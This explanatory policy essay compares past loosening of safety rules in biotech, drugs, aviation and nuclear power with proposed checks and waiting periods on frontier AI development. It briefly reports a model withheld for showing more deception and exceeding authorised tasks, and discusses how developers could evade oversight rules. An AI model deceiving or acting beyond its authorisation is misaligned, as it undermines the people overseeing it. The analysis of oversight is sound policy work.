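The United States had foreign rivals in biotechnology. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter of a 1984 study for Congress, compares the United States with West Germany, Britain, France, Switzerland and Japan. It concludes that the countries with the fewest restrictions and the least uncertainty would have an advantage in selling biotechnology. A National Academies publication quotes Al Gore, then a senator, as saying that America already faced serious foreign competition in biotechnology and that he wanted the country to stay ahead. Drug companies also took their complaints about the rules directly to the NIH.

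Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that, under pressures like these, governments, companies and scientists got the controls lifted because it suited them, without having resolved the technical questions about risk.

The most direct test of the danger came late, which is some evidence for Wright's view. NIH scientists gave mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, either by mouth or by injection. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, but the scientists published these results in March 1979, two months after the first relaxation of the rules took effect.

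Still, there was plenty of other evidence by then that the risks were low. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 that generally concluded the feared super-pathogens would not appear. Laboratories had also been doing these experiments since 1976, and *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* (National Library of Medicine) notes that none of the *E. coli* experiments had caused harm by the time the NIH eased the rules on them.

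The scope of the changes also suggests that learning about the risks helped to loosen the rules. The biggest exemptions were for K-12, which scientists had studied most. In April 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. Baltimore had been among the first to call for caution and had helped to organise the Asilomar meeting. But the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory and required advance review of certain experiments. Officials who cared only about keeping up with Japan would have had no reason to reject the biologists' proposal.

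Japan is evidence against the idea that competition eroded the rules. Of the six countries, it had the most restrictive rules on large-scale work, which companies need to do before they can sell anything. Any experiment using more than 20 litres of culture needed government permission, and only six companies had obtained it. If fear of rivals had been the main reason for loosening, Japan should have been among the first to loosen, but in 1983 it was still only preparing to do so.

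Learning therefore explains most of the change, though competition probably made governments quicker to act on what they had learned. The rules also slowed research only modestly while they lasted. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by at most two or three years.

### Faster drug reviews after 1992

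By the 1980s, drug companies and patients had complained for years that new medicines reached Americans later than Europeans. The AIDS epidemic made the complaint much harder to ignore, because people were dying while they waited. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, 30 years after the law that had slowed approvals. Companies now pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a drug, more than $4 million for most new ones. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines in return.

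The average drug approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, according to *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months, to the 1992 act and its 1997 renewal. Most of this effect came in the first five years.

The FDA got faster largely because it had more people, and mostly did not weaken its checks. Companies still had to show the same evidence. Pressure from patients mattered more than pressure from foreign rivals. However, a deadline can weaken a check even if the formal standard stays the same, because a reviewer who still has doubts when time runs out may approve the drug anyway.

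In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to turn out to be dangerous. The odds that a company later withdrew such a drug for safety reasons were about five and a half times as high as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could have been anything from just above one to nearly 28. The FDA disputed the findings, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time.

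Even if the deadlines did let some dangerous drugs through, the faster reviews may have been worth it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They estimate that patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Philipson and Sun report the same comparison in money, with a gain of $18–31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion, so the lowest gain is only slightly more than the highest cost.

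The number of years of life lost to withdrawn drugs depends heavily on a single drug. Vioxx, a painkiller, went on sale in May 1999 after a six-month review, and its maker withdrew it in September 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of those people died and each lost ten years of life, Vioxx alone accounted for 220,000 to 350,000 lost years, several times the supposed maximum for all the withdrawn drugs.

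But a slower review would probably not have kept Vioxx off the market, because no large trial showed the danger until 2000. If seven more months of review had only delayed the launch, they would have prevented about a tenth of the harm, saving 22,000 to 35,000 years of life on these assumptions. The deadlines did more harm than good only if a longer review would have led the FDA to notice the problem, which nobody can establish now.

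### Boeing and Airbus

The clearest case of loosened rules is in aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of American airliner, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. In 2005 it began letting companies choose and manage those employees themselves. Boeing began working under this system in 2009.

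In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular plane with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Boeing gave up on designing a new plane and within weeks launched the 737 MAX, an existing model with new engines.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, and designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if that training proved necessary. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing made the software more powerful during testing without properly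 informing the FAA officials who were assessing it.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had handed more of the checking to Boeing as the process went on. Boeing's employees were at first responsible for 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the plane met the rules, and by November 2016 for 79 of 91. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two of the planes, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

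Learning explains part of this, since American airlines had an outstanding safety record in the years before the crashes, which was a reason to trust manufacturers with more of the work. But that record was little evidence about the safety of new software that could override a pilot, and nobody had shown that MCAS was safe enough to need less scrutiny. The delegation system also began before the A320neo, so Airbus can't have caused all of it. But the rivalry made every month of delay and every additional requirement more expensive for Boeing, just as Boeing was taking over more of the checking.

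The formal safety standards hardly changed during this period. A government could similarly keep a strict alignment check in law while letting developers carry out most of it themselves. The weakening of oversight took six years counting from the launch of the 737 MAX, or twelve counting from the 2005 rule. Congress reversed part of it in December 2020, less than two years after the second crash, by giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

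### Gene-edited crops and drug trials

A 2018 European court ruling put gene-edited crops under the same rules as older GM crops. By then Argentina and the United States had exempted many gene-edited crops from their GM rules, and Japan, Britain and China later eased theirs. European seed companies, farmers and plant scientists warned that the EU would fall behind. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025, seven years after the ruling.

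Under the deal, plants with a limited number of small edits, of a kind that ordinary breeding could also produce, would no longer need the full GM risk assessment, but more heavily altered plants still would. This matches the scientific evidence fairly well, since the EU's food safety agency found no new hazards from small edits in 2020 compared with conventional breeding. The EU did learn from the evidence, but competition is probably why it acted on this finding after decades of ignoring similar advice about older GM crops.

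Competition with China has more openly influenced recent changes to American drug approval. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promise some companies a decision within one or two months. In February 2026 its leaders said that one large trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough to approve a drug, instead of the two trials the agency had traditionally wanted. Officials have cited China's rapid growth in early drug trials as a reason to speed up American ones.

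A second trial reduces the risk of approving a useless drug by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. The supporting evidence reduces the risk from relying on a single trial, and the FDA already approved many drugs on one trial, as the law has allowed since 1997. The agency's leaders also argue that modern biology makes a second trial less necessary. If they are right, the change is an example of learning, but it will take years to see whether more useless drugs are approved. If it is erosion, it took about a year from the arrival of a new administration, much less time than in any of the earlier cases.

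### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US government expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. No company started building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013, and the first of those begun in 2013 did not enter service until 2023.

Safety rules were one cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, repeatedly added requirements, including for reactors already under construction, and it added many more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A builder might have to tear out finished work and redo it while paying interest on billions of dollars.

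But much of the increase in cost had other causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study of American nuclear plants that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They attributed to safety regulation only about a third of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor. Regulation's full share could be larger, because some of the engineering and supervision was done to satisfy the regulator.

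If a plant's cost tripled and regulation caused a third of the increase, the plant would still have cost 2.3 times as much as before without the regulation. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after 1973, and interest rates rose. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. The rules by themselves would have slowed nuclear power, but they probably would not have stopped it.

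AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that by forgoing nuclear power, some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, mostly because other power plants pollute the air. Yet there was little competitive pressure to loosen the rules. An American utility didn't lose customers to France when France built cheaper reactors, because electricity can't cross the Atlantic. The utility could also make money without fighting the rules, by building a coal or gas plant instead and passing the cost on to its customers.

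US safety rules for nuclear reactors held for more than four decades, but mainly while nobody had much to gain by weakening them. That has begun to change. Data centres for AI have increased the demand for electricity, and China and Russia have become the leading builders of reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In another order signed at the same time, he complained that Russian and Chinese designs accounted for 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017.

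### Edited embryos and infected volunteers

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Because the edits were made in embryos, the girls could pass them on to their own children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made such experiments a crime. Most countries with a policy on such experiments prohibit them, and since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering applications to carry them out.

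No race between countries followed, though one easily could have. China had the skills and had just shown that it could be first, but it punished the scientist instead of backing him. One reason there was no race is that the technique still offers very little. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, without the risk of a faulty edit. The ban has not faced a serious test, but one may be coming. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised $30 million to work on embryo editing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had looked at countries where the law might allow the work.

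The restrictions on infection trials, also called human challenge trials, stayed in place under much greater pressure. In these trials researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. In early 2020 several scientists proposed using them to get Covid-19 vaccines sooner, which could have saved a huge number of lives, and thousands of people volunteered. But regulators and ethics committees were reluctant to let researchers infect healthy people with a new disease that had no cure. Britain began the first Covid-19 challenge trial in March 2021, after its vaccination campaign had started, and exposed 36 young adults to the virus, none of whom became seriously ill.

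The norm against deliberately infecting volunteers held for diseases that doctors couldn't reliably treat. But researchers have infected volunteers with malaria and influenza for decades, and the FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based partly on a trial that deliberately exposed volunteers to cholera.

The requirement for large vaccine trials also held, under even more direct pressure. Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020, before testing it in a large trial, and China gave some of its vaccines to soldiers and workers early. President Trump wanted an American vaccine before the November election. In September, nine Western vaccine developers publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective. The rule was delaying them, but they had a commercial reason to defend it, because people won't take a vaccine they don't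 trust.

### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger's essay for AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses such cases to argue that regulation could stall AI for decades while the rest of society carried on as usual. He is replying to people who think only a global police state could stop AI progress, because research would otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest.

Heninger thinks this exaggerates how easily innovation moves. Most of the new ideas in an industry come from one or a few cities, and these centres depend on educated workers, available capital, the rule of law and much else. If regulation destroys a centre, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Nuclear power is his main example. Countries that kept building reactors still use designs from before 1970, so American regulation seems to have slowed research everywhere.

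He also distinguishes inventing a technology from copying it. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. Copying is easier because the copier already knows that the technology works and can often obtain the design. A rule that binds the leading countries could therefore stop the frontier from advancing even if it couldn't stop others from catching up.

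Heninger accepts that AI differs in some ways. Researchers can work remotely, anyone can send a finished system abroad as software, and simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would be extremely valuable to whoever adopted it. But he points out that some stages of the supply chain for the most advanced chips have only one or a few capable companies, and that training leading models takes a lot of computing power, which governments can track.

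The main objection is that most of his cases offered rivals much less than AI does. No country could have overtaken the United States by building cheaper reactors or editing embryos. Nuclear weapons, which did offer an enormous advantage, are the strongest evidence against his argument. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all built them despite American attempts to keep the technology secret, and the treaty limiting their spread came only after five countries had them.

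Heninger replies that policymakers don't know how valuable AI will be. They only hear people claim that it will be valuable, and people claim the same about many technologies that disappoint. This reply was stronger when he made it in 2023 than it is now, because companies already pay a great deal for work that AI systems do. It could still apply to the largest promised benefits, which nobody has seen yet.

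Heninger's examples also come from a project that looked for technologies people had resisted, so they can't show how often resistance succeeds. He says that most technologies never face a ban and that effective bans take a concerted effort. But he needs to show only that a long halt is possible under ordinary institutions, and the cases show that. They may even understate what future governments could do. A reader of the LessWrong version of the essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, objects that historical analogies leave out the falling cost of surveillance, which could let governments enforce rules far more thoroughly.

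### What separates the rules that held

Four differences between the cases seem to matter: how much a rival could gain, whether the work could move abroad, whether anyone would notice a breach, and who would suffer if something went wrong.

| Rule | Gain from weakening it | Could the work move? | Would a breach be noticed? | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Very large for Boeing | Not easily | Not before an accident | Passengers |
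| EU rules on gene-edited crops | Moderate for seed companies | Yes | Often not | Farmers and consumers |
| US drug trials | Large for drug companies | Early trials can | Usually | Patients |
| US nuclear power | Small for most utilities until recently | No | Yes | People living nearby |
| Editing embryos | Small so far | Yes | Usually, after a birth | The child |
| Covid-19 infection trials | Huge for society, small for companies | Partly | Yes | The volunteer |

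Whether rules are loosened seems to depend more on the gain to particular companies than on the gain to society. Earlier Covid-19 vaccines would have been worth far more to the world than the 737 MAX, but no company stood to lose its main business if regulators refused to allow challenge trials, whereas Boeing could have lost its own to Airbus. Companies fight hardest against a rule when delay would let a particular rival take their customers.

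The ability to move abroad only partly explains when competition loosened the rules. Embryo editing could move easily, yet the bans have mostly held, while the rules for Boeing were loosened even though it could not realistically have left the United States. Governments can also punish people for what they do abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist at the University of California, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients in Israel and Italy without permission. The NIH investigated and restricted his funding for years. The punishment worked because Cline came home and needed the money. A company that moved its whole business abroad would be harder to punish.

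Rules are harder to keep when breaches can be hidden, because nobody wants to obey a rule that rivals may be breaking in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Small edits to a crop can look exactly like natural mutations, so Europe could not reliably keep unapproved gene-edited food out of its imports. This was one of the practical arguments for changing the law. Secret breaches are less of a problem for rules on nuclear reactors, which are very hard to hide.

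The people who might be harmed influence a rule most when they are easy to identify. If a volunteer dies in an infection trial, everyone knows who died and who approved the trial, but nobody can identify the people who died because a vaccine came a month late. Regulators therefore tend to be cautious. During the AIDS epidemic, the pressure on drug reviewers reversed because the patients harmed by delay organised and protested outside the FDA. In aviation, the possible victims were passengers who had never heard of MCAS, so nobody spoke for them until the planes crashed.

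We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because there are so few cases and several of the differences usually occur together. The strongest candidate is the size of the gain from loosening the rules, because it also explains a change over time. American nuclear rules came under serious pressure only once weakening them became valuable, although reactors were as visible, immovable and frightening to their neighbours as before.

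## Where AI safety checks sit and how long they take

Unlike an airliner or a reactor, an AI model can be useful to its developer long before it is released to the public. How much a safety check slows AI research therefore depends on when the developer has to stop and wait for it.

### Three points for a check

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The developer's staff then start using the model, and the public gets it later, if at all. A government could require a check before training, before internal use or before public release.

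Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator can examine only the developer's plans, security and earlier models, and try to predict what the new model will be able to do. Such a check could still be worth having, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.

A check before internal use lets testers examine the model itself, but the developer can't use the model for research during the check. A check before release can draw on more evidence, including what the model did when staff used it, but by then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

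*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would apply at all three points. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable) and again when they began using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

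### Why a check on release leaves the research running

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people treat several kinds of AI progress as one. Researchers invent new methods, such as a better way to train a model. Companies turn the methods into products. Other people and organisations then adopt the products, which can take decades because a hospital or a bank has to change how it works before it benefits much. A check on release mainly affects the last two steps.

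Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to argue that AI will change the economy slowly. They could be right about hospitals and banks, but we can't infer much about AI companies from that. A developer that uses its own model for AI research is both the inventor and the user, so its staff already understand the tool. Adoption in such a company can take far less than decades. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude went from leading under 1% of its research and development to leading 26% in six months.

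China's rules show how a release check can miss internal use. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require companies to complete a security assessment and a registration if their public AI services could influence public opinion. Companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt. Under these rules, a developer could use an unregistered model indefinitely to build its next one.

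A check on release can still slow research by delaying revenue and what developers learn from how customers use a model. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, treats this learning as a serious enough source of progress to propose stopping companies from training on customers' data. But a model can practise writing code or proving theorems without customers, because a computer can check the answers. These skills also matter most for AI research, so delaying public release by a few months probably doesn't slow that research much.

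### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much internal use already matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and data on headcount, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

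METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score rose at a fairly steady rate from March 2024 to October 2025 and has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

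The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settles on "around twice" for well-specified tasks but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

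METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though the faster rise in scores doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving at roughly 1.2 times its old rate. That gives a very rough idea of how much a complete ban on this extra AI help could slow Anthropic today. The slowdown would be larger if AI took over more of the research, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

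Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and takes no payment for such work, although Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The redactions are more a reason to treat the exact number as uncertain than to doubt that Anthropic has sped up.

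Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold in its public August report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under two and accepted that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If a legal requirement took effect at a factor of two, a company could keep its reported figure below that for months by choosing among defensible estimates.

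### The gap between internal and public models

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses a chart from METR's study to compare the best model most Anthropic employees could use each day with the best one available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model was ahead by an average of about five points on the index. The average rises to 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic withdrew its public model Claude Fable.

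Before the acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year, so gaining five points would have taken about four months. At 1.9 times that rate, it takes about two months.

Two months is the average gap at one company, but the gap is widest just before a release and can disappear just after one. The average probably understates the lead of the researchers who matter most, since they may get a new model before most employees do.

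Outside evaluators can examine AI companies' internal models without much difficulty if the companies cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The evaluators therefore examined models at the stage where a check on internal use would apply, but they did so by invitation, and the companies didn't have to wait for the results.

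### How long AI developers have waited so far

No law has yet imposed a long safety wait on a leading American model, so the existing delays were the companies' choice. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 to help them secure their software. Anthropic kept it from everyone else because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

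The public therefore waited 63 days. That is much shorter than the delay caused by the 1962 drug law, which held up each new drug by at least two years. But Anthropic had released its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the public's wait was about as long as the time between the two models.

Anthropic itself did not have to wait. According to the dates on METR's chart, most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview from late February, about three and a half months before the public got anything similar. If the model sped up research at all, it did so throughout the 63 days.

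OpenAI's longest known safety delay of the autumn was probably shorter. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so customers waited between 1 and 60 days longer than planned, depending on the exact dates. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

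Anthropic has since held back work at earlier stages of development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, delayed full internal use of another, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January. In the meantime, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

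| What the developer held back | Point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model for the public | Release | 63 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Release | 1 to 60 days |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Training | At least 42 days |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for the model in question, but researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models while they wait to start pretraining. Lifland reports a modelled delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

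These delays are a poor guide to how long a compulsory check would take, or how long it takes to find out whether a model is safe. A company chooses to wait when waiting does it little harm, and a model can also be late because the company is short of chips or wants to improve the product. The delays do show that leading developers can tolerate waiting one or two months.

METR's standard measurement of a time horizon takes at least one or two weeks in practice, while the study of Anthropic took 78 days. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. It was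 doing other work at the time, and a team devoted to one model could be quicker. Still, if Anthropic had needed an outside opinion before using its July models, it could easily have waited months.

### Waiting periods before a model may help build the next

On 30 November Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). This seems to be the first fixed wait aimed directly at the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic calls it an experiment and may lengthen it.

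Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that getting from the start of recursive self-improvement to a critical level of capability takes six more generations, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The commitment also allows other uses of the new model, such as safety research and security work. Fourteen days is roughly enough for a standard set of ability tests but far too short for a study like METR's.

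Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could increase it substantially. He points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. Because the wait would apply however large or small the new model's part in the work, lawmakers would not have to define exactly where between these extremes the danger begins.

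A waiting period gives testers time to find a problem, but once it ends, the developer may use the model whatever the tests found, unless another rule prevents it. In Amodei's outline, that rule is the government's power to block internal use.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a waiting period could operate day to day. The basic unit is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model at some moment in its training. The developer sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short code that identifies that exact copy. It then has to spend a fixed period testing the checkpoint, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90, before staff can use it for anything else.

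The developer can keep training while it waits, so the rule keeps research a fixed time behind training without stopping either. Suppose the waiting period is 30 days and the developer files a new checkpoint every ten days. After the first 30 days, staff get a new checkpoint every ten days, each 30 days old.

Wang considers the stricter alternative of blocking further training until the wait is over, but rejects it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints, so testers would see less. The delay would also create an overhang: unused ideas would pile up and let progress jump when training resumed.

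The post's proposed rule also guards against the gradual drift that 510(k) clearance allows in medical devices. A family of models comes under the rule once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. A developer therefore can't avoid the wait for long by making small improvements, provided the regulator can measure them.

### Making research use older or public models

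The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, with only models that finished training at least nine months earlier allowed to carry out or assist AI research. If this rule had applied in early December 2026, the best Claude model available to Anthropic's researchers would have been something like the early Mythos Preview that staff began using in February.

The nine months don't apply to release, so the public would normally get a model before the developer could use it for research, whereas at present the developer uses it first. The AI Futures Project counts the change as an advantage, because society would have time to react to what a model can do before that model helped to build a better one.

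In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes making that reversal compulsory. No model could help build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. Brinton's proposal is simpler. It would limit AI research to models the public can already use, with no fixed period.

Brinton's proposal would probably let a company avoid most of the wait by releasing each model as soon as training finished. This would make the public better informed but could also mean less testing before release. Under Patel's proposal, even a company that did this would have to wait 90 days. If preparing a model for release still took two months, the total wait would be about five months.

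Under all these rules, the developer can still use an older model while waiting, so the length of the wait matters less than how much worse that model is. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the newest model's time horizon will exceed the permitted model's by the following factors.

| Rule | Minimum wait | Newest model's horizon ÷ permitted model's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days after training | 1.08 |
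| Amodei's proposal for law | 60 to 90 days after training | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Patel's proposal | 90 days after release | 1.7 or more |
| AI Futures Project's rule | 9 months after training | 4.8 |

An 8% difference would be hard to notice in practice, though a researcher would certainly notice if a model could handle tasks only a fifth as long. Published estimates of how much the shorter rules would slow AI are correspondingly modest. For example, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive about four months later.

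The factors in the table grow if progress speeds up. If time horizons doubled every month, a nine-month-old model would be nine doublings behind, a factor of 512. The AI Futures Project argues that this should make the rule easier to accept for people who doubt a takeoff is coming, because the rule would be a small burden if they turned out to be right.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag of this kind from a freeze. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from AI research, and the level doesn't rise as time passes. With a nine-month lag, a breakthrough starts to speed up research nine months later. With a freeze, it never does unless the government raises the limit.

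Elifland and romeo slightly prefer a different approach, capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's version would reserve 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company has to publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A cap slows human-led research as well as automated research, and it works from the first day, whereas a lag has little effect until the models doing the research are good enough for the difference to matter. They think the best policy would combine a cap with a lag.

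### What an auditor would have to see

To enforce a rule on internal use, someone has to be able to tell whether a company is breaking it. For most of these proposals, the hard part is deciding what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might use a new model to fix a program that both the safety team and the training team rely on. Anthropic's commitment covers research aimed at improving capabilities, so an auditor would need to know the engineer's purpose, which would be hard to establish from the records.

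A broader ban is easier to enforce. Under Wang's rule, any internal use during the wait other than safety testing is a breach, whatever its purpose. This also prevents the developer from using the new model to strengthen its security, although the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint to deal with a specific emergency. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. It would ideally exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

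Companies could also try to outsource the restricted work. If a developer had released a model to the public but couldn't yet use it for research, a contractor could use the public version to produce training data and sell it to the developer. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for its limits on computing power, and proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Any rule that allowed release before internal use would need a similar restriction.

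As Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, even after 11 weeks inside the company. The access it had was enough to estimate how fast the company was improving, but probably not enough to prove that nobody had used a particular model on a particular day. An auditor enforcing a 14-day wait would need something closer to complete records of who used which model and for what. AI companies can record this far more easily than a drug company can record what its chemists are thinking about, because almost all the work passes through the AI companies' own computers.

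### Where the bills in Congress would act

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous models.

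Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a full approval rule, with a veto as well as tests, but it applies at release, the last of the three points. If the regulator took 90 days to review each model and the developer could use the model internally during that time, the public would get each model three months later. The research would lose only the revenue and customer feedback from those months.

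The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach further into AI companies by placing government evaluators inside them, where they could see how staff use unreleased models. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Whether such a limit slowed a takeoff would depend on which models the regulator measured. If it measured only released models, a company could comply by releasing improvements slowly while its internal models advanced much faster. A limit that also covered internal models would restrict the research itself, more directly than any waiting period would.

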